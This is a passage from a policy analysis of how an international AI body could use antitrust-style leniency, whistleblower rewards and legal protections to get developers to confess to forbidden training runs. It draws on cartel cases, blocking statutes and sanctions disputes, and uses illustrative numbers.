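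An AI body could adopt a similar rule. If an engineer told a developer's lawyers about an undeclared training run, the developer would have perhaps two weeks to confess. If it stayed silent and the engineer went to the body, the developer could no longer obtain leniency. Under a scheme that protected only the engineer, the developer would have no such reason to come forward.

In July 2025 the Antitrust Division also began offering rewards to whistleblowers. Rewards could help leniency by making employees more likely to talk, which should frighten companies into confessing sooner. But they could also interfere with it, because an employee who wants the money may go straight to prosecutors and leave the company unaware of the offence until it is too late to be first. Leniency can also undermine rewards, because they are a percentage of the fine and a company that reports first pays none.

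An AI body could reduce these problems by paying a fixed sum to employees who reported a violation to their employer before coming to the body. The developer would still have a chance to confess, and the employee would lose nothing by giving it that chance. However, the developer would have time to destroy records or pressure the employee. If the employee feared either, the body would have to pay the same sum for a direct report.

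### More detection, with and without a penalty

The worked example can show how much employees might add if each one who knows about the violation has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it. The developer that acted alone has a 15 per cent chance of discovery by inspectors and would lose 100 by confessing. These numbers are invented, except for the 287 people that OpenAI credited for GPT-4.

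| Employees who know | Chance of discovery | Expected penalty for silence if the sanction is 500 | Expected penalty for silence if the sanction is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 75 | 3 |
| 10 | 19% | 96 | 4 |
| 50 | 34% | 169 | 7 |
| 287 | 80% | 399 | 16 |

With a sanction of 500, the developer does better by confessing once 13 employees know about the violation. So employees can give a lone violator the reason to confess that a partner would otherwise provide, even if each employee is very unlikely to talk. The sanction needed to induce a confession also falls, from about 667 if no employee knows to about 125 if 287 do. An agreement with good protection for whistleblowers could therefore use lower penalties, which states would find easier to accept.

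The calculation probably overstates how effective employees would be. People who work together share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not independent. If a threat from their government cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 per cent, 50 employees would no longer be enough to make the developer confess. Dividing up the work so that only ten people knew would have the same effect.

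If the sanction is 20, the developer makes the same choice however many informants there are. More informants would still help the body learn about violations, and it could then warn its members. For a body without serious penalties, employees and inspectors are worth more than a leniency programme.

When penalties are serious, leniency can add to what employees reveal. An engineer may know about one part of a hidden project, while the developer has the training records, the model and the names of everyone who helped. In Motta and Polo's model, firms become willing to confess once an inquiry has opened, and an engineer's tip could prompt one.

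Penalties may also matter to informants. At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. If developers went unpunished after an employee risked a career to expose them, other employees would have less reason to report.

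## What changes when the home state protects the developer

In the worked example, a developer with a partner stays silent if its home state would block the penalty more than 37.5 per cent of the time. How far a government would go to block it depends largely on whether it knew nothing of the violation, knew and did nothing, or ordered the work itself. Confession becomes more dangerous the more deeply the government is involved, because the developer's evidence then incriminates officials as well as the company.

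### When the government does not know

A developer that has hidden a training run from everyone, including its own government, has the best chance of confessing safely. It would still face any penalty under its home state's law and the anger of officials it had embarrassed in front of other countries. Its staff might lose their jobs, but they would have less reason to fear prison, because ordinary commercial research is rarely a state secret.

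Export-control law is a possible exception. In the United States, wilfully sending controlled technology abroad without a licence can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the technical details of an advanced model might count. A careful developer would therefore ask its government's permission before showing foreign inspectors how the model worked, and the government would then hear of the violation before the international AI body did.

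If a developer confesses to its home state, the state could pass the confession on to the international body, as South Korea did with its scientists' nuclear experiments, or it could ask the developer to keep quiet. The developer could make a cover-up harder by notifying the body on the same day it tells the state, without giving technical details.

The body would also find it hard to tell whether a government really had known nothing, as South Korea claimed, because any government in that position would have reason to say so.

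### When the government tolerates the violation

A government might discover a hidden training run and let it continue because the model would help its economy or its army. Governments have long tolerated cartels that hurt only foreigners. Since 1918, the United States has exempted associations of exporters from much of its antitrust law, as long as they do not restrain trade inside the country.

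If the developer confessed, its records might show that officials had known about the violation. Those officials could punish it without mentioning the confession. They could cancel its contracts, delay its export licences, refuse visas to its foreign engineers or open a tax investigation. Employees might also lose their security clearances, and with those their careers in government work. The body would struggle to prove that any of this was retaliation.

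But a government that has only ignored a training run has promised the developer nothing. If inspectors found the run, officials could deny knowing about it and let the company take the blame. A developer that expected this might prefer to confess while it could still give its own account.

### When the government ordered the violation

A government that ordered the work has probably also made it secret. An American who passes national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it risks up to ten years in prison, and much more for deliberately helping a foreign government. In China, supplying state secrets or intelligence to an organisation outside the country normally brings five to ten years, and life imprisonment in the most serious cases. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, also covers documents and data related to national security and interests,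 which officials could easily interpret to include a record of a military training run.

The employees who prepared the confession would therefore risk prison for doing so, and leniency from an international body would not stop prosecutors in their own country. The threat of prison, which pushed executives towards confession in the American cartel cases, would give these employees a reason to stay silent.

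The body would also have to decide whether to punish developers that broke the rules on their government's orders. If it excused them, they would have no penalty to escape by confessing, and if it punished them, they would probably still fear their own government more. The body would be more likely to get evidence from an engineer who had left the country or a foreign supplier outside the government's control.

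The developer's government could punish even a foreign supplier for confessing. The cloud provider in the earlier example expected to lose 37.5 by staying silent and 30 by confessing. If the government retaliated by steering away another customer worth 10, the provider would expect to lose 40 by confessing, so it would stay silent.

The earlier inequality can include the government's part. Let k be the chance that the home state blocks the penalty, and H what it makes the developer lose for confessing, including a money value for its staff's risk of prison. As before, d is the chance of discovery if the developer stays silent, S the sanction, B the gain from continuing and R the remaining exposure, which here leaves out H. The developer does better by confessing if:

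(1 − k) × d × S > B + R + H

The table uses the original numbers (d = 0.32, S = 500, B + R = 100) and invented values for k and H.

| What the government did | Chance it blocks the penalty (k) | Cost it imposes for confessing (H) | Expected penalty for silence | Cost of confessing | Sanction needed for a confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know | 10% | 30 | 144 | 130 | 451 |
| Tolerated the violation | 50% | 50 | 80 | 150 | 938 |
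| Ordered the violation | 90% | 200 | 16 | 300 | 9,375 |

Only the developer whose government did not know about the violation would confess. The table probably overstates the body's chances against a government that ordered the violation, because it keeps the chance of discovery at 32 per cent. Such a government can make discovery less likely by hiding a data centre on a military base and choosing who works there.

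Governments do not always protect the companies they own. CNTIC, a Chinese state-owned company, accepted a World Bank penalty for misconduct that probably mattered little to Beijing.

### The vitamin C cartel

American courts have dealt with a cartel whose government said it had ordered the price-fixing. In 2005 two American companies that bought vitamin C sued Chinese exporters for fixing its price. The exporters did not deny it but argued that Chinese law had compelled them. China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that it had required the price-fixing to help a young industry grow. Jones Day's *Second Circuit Once Again Overturns on Comity Grounds Multimillion Dollar Price-Fixing Judgment* (2021) reports a verdict of $147 million against the exporters that went to trial.

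An appeals court threw the case out in 2016, and the buyers went to the Supreme Court. BNN Bloomberg's *Supreme Court Backs Trump, Vitamin Purchasers in China Clash* reports that the Trump administration supported the buyers, while the Chinese ministry supported the exporters. On 14 June 2018 the justices ruled unanimously for the buyers. They held that an American court should give a foreign government's account of its own law "respectful consideration" but does not have to accept it as conclusive, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*.

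The ministry's account was open to doubt, because China had told the World Trade Organization that it no longer administered vitamin C exports (Cleary Gottlieb, *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies*). But when the appeals court reconsidered the case in 2021, two of its three judges still found that Chinese law had required the price-fixing. They relied on Chinese regulations, administrative documents from the time and industry reports as well as the ministry's word. Because the exporters could not have obeyed both countries' laws, the court ordered the case dismissed on grounds of comity, the respect that courts show to other countries' laws. *Divined Comity* (2023), an article in a Fordham law journal, calls the result a grave precedent for Americans harmed by foreign companies.

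The exporters' protection was far from certain during the litigation. The case took 16 years, and every defendant except Hebei Welcome and its parent company settled, according to Justia's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2021). A company with its government's support may still pay to settle a lawsuit if it cannot tell whether that support will be enough.

The European and Japanese members of the older vitamin cartel had no government order to cite, and one of them, Rhône-Poulenc, confessed to win leniency. The comparison with the vitamin C case is imperfect, because private buyers brought that case and could not have sent anyone to prison, while prosecutors pursued the older cartel.

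No treaty forbade China to order the price-fixing, so it could tell an American court that it had done so. A government that said it had ordered work banned by an AI agreement would be admitting its own violation. It would be more likely to deny any part in the work, and the developer might then have to choose between taking all the blame and contradicting its government.

### How De Beers came within reach

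De Beers, the diamond company founded in South Africa, relied more on staying beyond the reach of American courts than on a government's protection. In February 1994 an American grand jury indicted its Swiss subsidiary, De Beers Centenary, along with General Electric and two individuals, for conspiring to raise the price of industrial diamonds. General Electric stood trial and was acquitted. De Beers did not stand trial because the court had no jurisdiction over it (Department of Justice, *De Beers Centenary AG Pleads Guilty to Price-Fixing Indictment*, 2004).

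De Beers sold its diamonds in the United States only through intermediaries, so it could profit from American buyers without keeping a business there that a court could seize. According to CBS News, it had done this since shortly after the Second World War, when the US government first accused it of price-fixing.

By 2004 this arrangement suited De Beers less well. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that the company's hold on the supply of rough diamonds was weakening and that it wanted new markets. The United States accounted for half of the world diamond market, according to Deseret News' *DeBeers pleads guilty to price fixing charges*. After months of negotiation, De Beers accepted the court's jurisdiction, pleaded guilty and paid a $10 million fine, the basic statutory maximum when it committed the offence. The Northern Miner's *De Beers settles US cartel charges* reports that the company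 also settled a related civil suit for $26 million. Together, the payments came to about 5 per cent of its 2003 earnings of $676 million. In return, De Beers could sell directly to American customers again.

So De Beers, which prosecutors could not bring to court, eventually admitted its role to gain market access, but only after its own plans had changed. The admission came too late to help much, because the court had already acquitted the company De Beers admitted conspiring with, and American law does not allow prosecutors to try a defendant again after an acquittal. A developer might similarly admit to a secret training run years later, when it wanted to enter a new market. By then its model could be obsolete, or could already have done the damage the agreement was meant to prevent.

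### Laws against helping foreign enforcers

Several governments have gone further and made it illegal for their companies to help American antitrust cases. In the early 1970s, uranium producers from Canada, Australia, South Africa, France and Britain ran a cartel, with encouragement from some of their governments. Much of what outsiders knew about it came from papers taken from an Australian mining company. In 1976, as American investigators and the reactor maker Westinghouse pursued the producers, Canada made it an offence to disclose documents about the cartel, and Australia passed its own law.

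Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act followed in 1980. It lets a minister forbid British companies to give documents to foreign courts and authorities. It also lets a British company that has paid treble damages abroad sue to recover the amount above the actual loss. France passed a broader law the same year, which forbids anyone to disclose commercial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, except under a treaty or other agreed procedure. An individual who breaks it risks six months in prison.

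Blocking laws have often been weaker in practice than on paper. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order two aircraft makers owned by the French state to produce evidence despite France's blocking law. French courts have rarely convicted anyone under that law. Rhône-Poulenc confessed to American prosecutors while it was in force, so a blocking law need not prevent a confession that the government is willing to allow.

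China's Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. An international AI body might not count as either, but few developers would want to test that. An AI agreement could build on the French exception for treaties by requiring every member to change its law so that developers could send evidence to the body without asking permission each time. This would protect a developer from prosecution for sending the evidence, but officials could still punish the developer in other ways.

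### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

A government can also try to disable the enforcer. The United States has never joined the International Criminal Court, which has investigated American soldiers in Afghanistan and issued arrest warrants for two Israeli leaders. In February 2025 Trump signed an order allowing sanctions over attempts to prosecute Americans, or citizens of allies that had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and another member of the prosecution staff, according to the Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026).

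The sanctions freeze officials' American assets and bar them and their families from the United States. Many banks and companies elsewhere also refuse to serve them. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, could no longer use her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her.

On 9 October 2026 the US administration sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reported that the measures cut the court off from dollars and from American banks and technology companies. A temporary licence lets most routine dealings continue until 7 April 2027. The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* reports that the State Department has said it may adjust this period depending on whether the court's members make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. The Week's *America’s war on the ICC* reports that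 by November the court was replacing its American software and had lost its insurer, Axa, which does business in the United States.

The US government has also urged the court's 125 members to leave. Venezuela and Chad announced over the summer that they would, which brought the number of withdrawals in a year to five. American pressure may not explain all of these, since Venezuela was itself under investigation.

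The court was still working in December, when its members held their annual meeting in The Hague and the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was on trial there. On 2 December Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights asked the EU to let the court bank with the European Central Bank. They feared it might otherwise be unable to pay its staff, according to Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump*. The EU had not yet used its Blocking Statute, which can forbid European companies from complying with American sanctions.

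An AI body would be at least as vulnerable as the court. It would need banks, insurance and secure computing, and its inspectors might not want to investigate a company in California if they could lose their credit cards for it. Sanctions could also apply to a developer that confesses. Americans need a licence to provide services to the court or for its benefit. If the United States applied the same rules to an AI body, an American developer might break the law just by helping inspectors check its records.

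The United States might treat an AI body less harshly than the International Criminal Court if it had joined the body and helped design it. Its main objection to the court is that it claims authority over countries that never accepted it. An AI body could avoid that objection by investigating only members' developers, but it would then have no authority over American developers unless the United States joined.

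### American pressure over European fines

The EU is harder to pressure because it has its own banks and a market that American companies want, but the US government has pressured it anyway. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social media platform, €120 million for breaking transparency and consumer rules in the Digital Services Act. A few weeks later, the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner.

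On 23 July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services. The US Trade Representative said the fine created uncertainty for the EU's trade deal with the United States (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day Trump announced an investigation of European trade practices, promised a substantial tariff and said the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

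Tariffs could cost the EU far more than it collects in fines. The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year, so a 1 per cent tariff would come to about €5 billion, more than five times the Google fine. American importers would bear part of that, but so would European exporters who had nothing to do with Google.

In September the Justice Department asked the EU's General Court to let it support X's appeal. This was the first time the US government had tried to intervene in a Digital Services Act enforcement case, according to International Business Times' *US Justice Department Formally Joins Musk's Legal Fight*. The Commission had already accepted X's plan to fix the violations in July, Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports. The plan included giving researchers more access to data. A developer might likewise comply with a foreign enforcer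 while its own government was still fighting the case.

Trump had apparently been slower to act on his threats than he promised. On 28 November, the Townhall column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging him to formally open the digital trade investigation. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that he had proposed new tariffs on the EU and 13 other trading partners that week, but over excess industrial capacity.

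The Commission fined Google seven months after the sanctions on Breton, despite American pressure. That pressure may still have made some fines smaller or discouraged other cases, which outsiders would find hard to detect. A developer deciding whether to confess would have to guess whether the Commission would act against an American AI company during a trade dispute. The more it doubted that, the smaller the penalty it would expect for staying silent.

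The dispute also shows how quickly a government can see fines on its companies as a way of taking their money. The same Townhall column complains that France's Europe minister described one Google fine of about $5 billion as a new source of revenue for the EU budget. An AI body might attract less suspicion if its fines did not go to the accused developer's foreign competitors or their governments.

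### How Washington and Beijing control their developers

A government that supervises its developers closely will find it harder to claim that it knew nothing about a violation. It can also more easily punish a developer for confessing. The United States and China are both moving toward closer supervision.

MacCarthy argues that Washington has in effect created a licensing system for AI models. Officials use export controls to decide whether a model is available to the public, only to approved users, or to nobody. He writes that they acted partly because they suspected people in China could use American models to attack American infrastructure. The June directive that led Anthropic to disable two models for 18 days showed how much power this gives officials. Biometric Update reported that it also raised questions about the government's evidence and how anyone could review it.

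The directive concerned foreign nationals' access to the models, and most inspectors from an international body would be foreign nationals. A similar order could therefore stop an American developer from showing inspectors a model it wanted to confess to training. The developer might be able to give them power bills and computing logs instead, unless the order covered those too.

The same power could help an AI body that Washington supported. A government that can take a model out of use within days could make a developer stop a forbidden training run and answer inspectors' questions. A fine from an international body probably would not have made Anthropic act so fast.

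MacCarthy thinks Chinese officials could easily adapt their existing content reviews of AI services to cover safety. They also influence which models Chinese companies use, and have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged security flaws. A Chinese developer that confessed against its government's wishes would risk its whole domestic business.

These controls mostly concern the release and use of models, so American and Chinese officials may know less about secret training than their power suggests. But foreign governments will probably assume that these officials know everything, and might treat a developer's confession as proof that its government was involved.

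### Why a government might welcome a confession

A government that wants an AI agreement to last has reason to expose a developer that breaks it. The agreement also restrains the government's rivals, who may abandon it if they believe the government is cheating. If the developer confesses promptly, the government can show that the developer acted alone and that the country's regulators have dealt with the matter. The confession also tells the government about a dangerous project outside its control, and no government is likely to want such a project.

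Suppose an agreement is worth $10 billion to a state and would collapse if the state were caught covering up a violation. The state learns that one of its developers has trained a forbidden model. Keeping the model is worth $1 billion to the state, and reporting it would cost another $200 million in embarrassment and extra inspections. The state does better to report the violation if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 12 per cent. If the model were worth $4 billion, the threshold would be 42 per cent. A government is therefore most likely to welcome confessions about models that matter little to national power.

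Governments have sometimes tried to protect companies that confess. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran*, which arose from the older vitamin cartel, buyers sought treble damages in American courts for vitamins they had bought outside the United States. Germany, Canada and other countries told the Supreme Court that such lawsuits would make companies less willing to confess to antitrust authorities. The court ruled for the vitamin makers in 2004. These governments were defending their own leniency programmes, and a country that had promised leniency under an AI agreement might try to protect its developers in the same way.

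A supportive government could also increase the penalty for hiding a violation by barring any developer it caught doing so from public contracts. If the ban cost the developer 200 on top of the international sanction of 500, it would expect to lose 105 by staying silent, compared with 100 by confessing. Even a developer that had acted alone, with no partner who might report it, would then have reason to confess.

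The effect of home-state protection depends on how the agreement treats the government. If a developer's confession could lead to the state losing its certification, even a supportive government might prefer to keep the confession secret.

Inspectors should also be cautious when a government is eager for a developer to confess. Officials who ordered a training run might persuade the developer to say that it acted alone. The developer would receive leniency, perhaps with a quiet promise of future contracts, and the government would escape blame. Before granting leniency, the body would need records showing who paid for the chips and electricity, who approved the work and who received the results. A developer that had acted alone should be able to produce those records, if its government allowed them out of the country.

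## Whether the body could make a promise that developers trust

Even if its government allowed it to confess, a developer would have to hand over its evidence before it knew how it would be treated. If the international AI body then refused leniency, or another country did not honor the body's leniency, the developer could not take back its confession. Its decision to confess would therefore depend on what it could be sure of beforehand.

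### Why prosecutors gave up their discretion

This is why Hammond made predictability his third condition. Under the 1978 American policy, a company could give prosecutors evidence against itself and then learn that they had chosen to prosecute. Hammond found that such uncertainty does most harm when no investigation is under way. A company already under investigation may still confess and hope for leniency, because prosecutors might catch it anyway. Enforcers most need confessions from companies that nobody suspects, and those companies can keep quiet.

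Hammond called the automatic immunity introduced in 1993 "the abdication of prosecutorial discretion" and admitted that his colleagues had found it hard to let some applicants go unpunished. The Division also looked for ways to make companies eligible instead of reasons to exclude them, so that defence lawyers could tell their clients confidently what to expect. Hammond said that Canada and the European Union had also begun with flawed programmes.

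Besides introducing automatic immunity, the United States raised its penalties for cartels, which Hammond (2010) later acknowledged had been too light in the early 1990s. Some uncertainty can also help an enforcer. Lapenta notes that companies competing for a reduced fine may hand over more evidence if they don't know how much will be enough. That argument applies to later applicants, and much less to a first applicant deciding whether to come forward.

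Even automatic immunity has conditions, and the enforcer and the company can disagree about whether the company has met them. In 2004 the Antitrust Division withdrew leniency from Stolt-Nielsen, a tanker company, accusing it of staying in the cartel too long. Prosecutors obtained an indictment in 2006, but a federal judge dismissed it the next year because they had not shown that the company broke the agreement. An AI body would also need a court or tribunal that could make it keep its promises.

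### A promise that a council could refuse

States usually reserve an international body's important decisions for a council of their own representatives. If a council like the one in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues decided each leniency application, it would have at least as much discretion as American prosecutors had in 1978, and its members would have more reasons to use it. A rival of the developer's home state might want the developer punished, while an ally might trade its vote for something unrelated.

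In the worked example, the developer faces a sanction of 500 and confesses only if the risk of being refused leniency is at most 12 per cent. Suppose all 15 members of a council must agree to leniency, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 14 per cent, so the developer stays silent.

The council could instead set the rules in advance and let the body's staff apply them. A decision would stand unless a majority of the council voted to overturn it. Even if each of the 15 members independently had a 20 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that eight or more would object is under 1 per cent. The real risk would be higher, because allies tend to vote together. The World Trade Organization goes further and adopts its panels' rulings unless every member agrees to reject them.

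Governments may find immunity harder to accept than prosecutors did. A prosecutor who has to grant it loses a case, but a government might have to let a foreign developer go unpunished for work that had threatened its security.

### Immune in one country and punished in another

Immunity from one antitrust authority does not bind any other. A company that confesses everywhere may be first in some countries and second in others. If it has a 90 per cent chance of being first in each of five countries, and the chances are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of being first in all five.

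One authority may also pass a confession to another. Lapenta describes how Ecuador gave information from a leniency application to the Andean Community, a regional organisation, which used it to impose fines. A firm that receives leniency from one enforcer can also be punished by a different kind of enforcer. UBS, a Swiss bank, avoided a European fine of €2.5 billion by revealing a cartel in financial products linked to Japanese interest rates, but the US Justice Department prosecuted it for wire fraud, and it paid fines to American and British financial regulators.

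Each authority also decides for itself what counts as full cooperation. Wesseling (2015) warns in *Confession Consequences in a Crowded Investigative Environment* that applicants may face disproportionate demands when many authorities use this discretion at once.

Private lawsuits add to the cost. A company with immunity has little reason to appeal, so the decision against it usually becomes final before those against other cartel members. Customers can therefore sue it first.

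### What enforcers have tried

A marker holds an applicant's place in line while it investigates its own conduct, but only in one country. The European Union has partly extended this protection across borders. A company that applies to the European Commission can also send short summaries to national authorities. If the Commission drops the case, a national authority must let the company complete its application and treat it as filed on the date of the summary. The OECD has proposed a worldwide version, modelled on international patent applications, in which a marker from one body would secure the company's place in every participating country.

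The Antitrust Division's policy was to give foreign authorities nothing from a leniency applicant unless the applicant granted a waiver. A company could confess in Washington, apply for leniency elsewhere, and then let the authorities share what it had told them. Hammond conceded in 2003 that this policy gave applicants some control over investigations, but he thought companies would not come forward without it.

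Under the US Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA) of 2004, companies with leniency do not have to pay treble damages or damages for other cartel members' sales. A similar law could affect whether a developer comes forward. The developer in the worked example stays silent if its remaining exposure is above 120. A claim for 50 in actual losses would come to 150 if trebled, enough to keep it silent, but a law like ACPERA would limit the claim to 50.

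A company cannot be sure of the reduction when it confesses, because a court decides only later whether the company has cooperated well enough with its customers. The antitrust lawyer John Taladay argued in Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency… Where Do Things Stand?* (2019) that the Act was not working. The European Union also limits what an immune company owes, mainly to the losses of its own direct and indirect customers, but the company may have to pay others if the rest of the cartel cannot.

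Governments have also tried to bind their prosecutors. If a company has EU immunity, its employees who cooperate do not face criminal penalties in any member state, according to *Leniency Will Remain an Essential Part of the EU's Cartel Enforcement Toolkit* (Papanikolaou, 2019). Brazilian law lets the competition authority grant criminal immunity by itself, but the authority asks prosecutors to sign each agreement to prevent later challenges. Marcelo Calliari, a Brazilian competition lawyer, wrote in 2015 that this arrangement had worked so far but depended on the prosecutors' goodwill. An AI body would do better to obtain prosecutors' consent in the treaty than to ask for it after each confession.

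### When sharing confessions produces fewer of them

Cooperation between enforcers can make confession more or less attractive. Choi and Gerlach (2010), in *Global Cartels, Leniency Programs and International Antitrust Cooperation*, model two identical firms that sell the same product in two identical countries. Each country has its own antitrust authority, which sometimes receives a lead and opens an investigation. The firms then decide whether to confess in one country, both or neither. The first to confess in a country pays no fine there, and the other pays in full. If both confess at once, each has an even chance of being treated as first. If neither confesses, the authority may still prove its case.

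When the authorities share nothing, firms that operate in both countries confess less often than firms that operate in only one. If both countries are investigating, a firm can confess in one and risk conviction in the other. It stands to lose future profits from both markets if it confesses in both, which helps to keep the second cartel secret.

Choi and Gerlach find that antitrust authorities in two countries get more confessions, and deter more cartels, if they share leads and the results of their own investigations but keep confessions confidential. Staying silent becomes riskier because a successful investigation in either country leads to conviction in both.

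Sharing the confessions too can have the opposite effect. The table uses the model's formulas with invented numbers. In each country, a firm earns 50 per period of successful collusion, and the fine is 100. The entries are each firm's expected payoff once both investigations are open.

| What the firms do | Each authority has a 40% chance of proving its case | Each authority has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
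| Confess to neither | −92 | −152 |
| Confess to one, which keeps it confidential | −60 | −90 |
| Confess to one, which shares it | −150 | −150 |
| Confess to both | −100 | −100 |

In both columns, the firms do best to confess to only one authority if confessions stay confidential. If the authorities share them, a confession in one country gets both firms convicted in the other, where neither has immunity. Firms facing weak authorities then confess to neither, and firms facing strong authorities confess to both. With these numbers, sharing stops the firms from confessing at all when each authority's chance of success is between about 27 and 42 per cent, and leads them to confess to both authorities when it is between 42 and 67 per cent.

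Choi and Gerlach conclude that authorities are right to be cautious about sharing what applicants tell them. Their model exaggerates the danger somewhat by assuming that a shared confession always leads to a conviction. It also leaves out the possibility that countries share immunity along with the evidence. If countries did, confessing to one authority would cost the firms 100 on average, the same as confessing to both, instead of 150. The firms in the 40 per cent column would still prefer silence, which would cost them 92. But a developer that had acted alone would have no rival that could confess first, and shared immunity would spare it the second country's entire fine.

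A new AI body with few inspectors would probably resemble the weak authorities. If it passed every confession straight to its members, developers might soon stop confessing.

### Whether companies have stopped applying

Antitrust leniency applications fell after the mid-2010s and have since partly recovered. The OECD's ten-year review of competition enforcement gives yearly changes for 46 jurisdictions, excluding the United States. With 2015 set at 100, those changes imply about 67 in 2019, 36 in 2020, 79 in 2023 and 63 in 2024. The OECD (2025) counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016.

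Leniency applications have recovered strongly in parts of Europe. A senior European Commission official reported in October 2024 that applications there had risen for a fourth year, according to A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024*. LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026) reports that French applications have grown by an average of 45 per cent a year since 2020, though 2020 was an unusually low starting point. France reformed its procedure only in December 2023, so the reform cannot have started the rise.

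The pandemic explains much of the collapse in 2020, when authorities carried out 64 per cent fewer surprise raids and companies had less to fear, but not the earlier decline.

Many lawyers blame the fall in leniency applications on private damages, which became easier to claim in Europe during the 2010s. In nine European jurisdictions that Lapenta examined, applications mostly fell after the damages rules changed, but in some the fall had begun earlier. Applications also fell in the United States, which had not changed its rules. In one laboratory experiment he cites, players applied for leniency less often when private claims were possible, but the difference was not statistically significant. Linklaters' *Leniency is back*, written in July 2025, also calls the evidence mixed.

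Authorities may have caused some of the decline by relying too heavily on confessions. Almost all the European Commission's cartel decisions between 2006 and 2017 came from immunity applications. If an authority moves its investigators onto cases that companies bring to it, other cartels have less reason to fear discovery and so less reason to apply. Generous settlements can also discourage applications, because a company can wait to be caught and still get a discount.

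A more hopeful explanation is that leniency worked and there are now fewer cartels to report. Lapenta doubts this, because some studies suggest that the share of cartels escaping detection is high and has changed little over several decades. Applying has also become more expensive. In a 2014 French survey, companies and lawyers named the administrative burden as the main reason not to apply.

Nobody has separated these causes, and several probably contributed. But immunity remained available throughout the decline, so a reliable promise from one enforcer does not guarantee that companies will keep confessing if they stop fearing detection or face growing costs elsewhere.

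### What an AI body could waive

An AI body could waive its own penalties, but it would need states' consent to waive theirs, preferably written into national law before any developer confessed.

| What the developer fears | Who could remove it | What would have to happen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile finding, or loss of the body's funding or computing time | The body | The treaty lets its staff waive these without a vote |
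| Fines and market bans under national AI laws | Each member state | The state requires its enforcers to honour the body's decision |
| Prosecution of employees for revealing technology or secrets | Mainly the home state | The state exempts disclosures to the body |
| Private damages | Each member's legislature | The state limits claims against a developer with leniency |
| Lost contracts, or penalties from states outside the agreement | No one reliably | The treaty can forbid retaliation by members, but not by others |

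The body could also promise not to refer a confessing developer to national enforcers, but this would give the developer little protection if those enforcers could open their own cases. The body should not promise to hide the violation from them, since they might need to act against the developer's partners.

Private damages would probably matter less than they do for cartels, because a cartel's customers can show that they overpaid, while a secret training run may harm nobody who can prove a loss. They would matter more if the model escaped and damaged other companies' computers. A limit on damages would then protect the developer at the expense of its victims, and states might reasonably refuse it.

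### Trade secrets in a confession

While a cartel's confession contains prices and customers' names, a developer's could contain the methods that give it its lead, and the body's inspectors might come from countries with competing developers.

For many violations, the body would not need to see the developer's methods. Electricity bills, chip inventories and logs of how long each job ran can show that a developer exceeded a limit on computing power. Inspectors would need more evidence if the violation concerned a forbidden kind of research or concealed test results. They could then read the relevant files on the developer's own computers without taking copies, and accept a ban on working for its rivals for several years.

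Antitrust law has some precedents for protecting the records afterwards. EU law bars courts from ordering disclosure of leniency statements in damages cases. For other confidential papers, judges can remove sensitive passages, limit access to a small group of named people or hold hearings in private. But Lapenta notes that authorities usually stop treating old information as confidential unless the company shows that it still matters, and that some countries let people suing for damages see the whole file.

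The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would create a larger gap by giving the United States and China all the information the technical body received. An AI body that wanted confessions would have to exempt them from such sharing. It could tell members at once that a violation had occurred and how serious it was, but release technical details only if the developer signed a waiver. It would also need an exception for emergencies, since a government could not be expected to wait for a developer's signature while a dangerous model was spreading.

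### The minimum terms of a credible offer

The following terms are inferred from the antitrust record rather than taken from a published proposal. They assume that somebody can seriously penalize developers that stay silent.

- The first developer to report a violation receives immunity automatically if it meets published conditions, even if the body has begun asking questions but cannot yet prove the case. A developer that acted alone receives a fixed, reduced penalty instead.
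- The body's staff decide by a fixed deadline. A majority of the council can overturn them only on published grounds, and the developer can appeal to an independent tribunal.
- A marker lodged with the body holds the developer's place with every member's enforcers.
- Each member changes its law before joining so that its enforcers and prosecutors must honour the body's decision, for employees as well as for the company.
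- The body keeps technical details confidential unless the developer agrees to release them or there is an immediate danger. If it refuses leniency, neither it nor any member may use the confession against the developer.
- The developer stops the violation, secures or deletes the forbidden model, and loses its immunity if it lies or hides part of what it did.

The fourth term would be the hardest to obtain because every member would have to agree to forgive foreign developers before knowing who they were. A smaller group of states might agree sooner, but their promise would not protect a developer from anyone outside the group. If outsiders could impose costs of more than 120, the developer in the worked example would stay silent even if every member kept its promise.

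Developers might also wait to see how the body treated others, as companies may have done with new antitrust programmes. The body could shorten the wait by publishing the reasons for its early decisions, with secrets removed, but it would still need a developer willing to go first.
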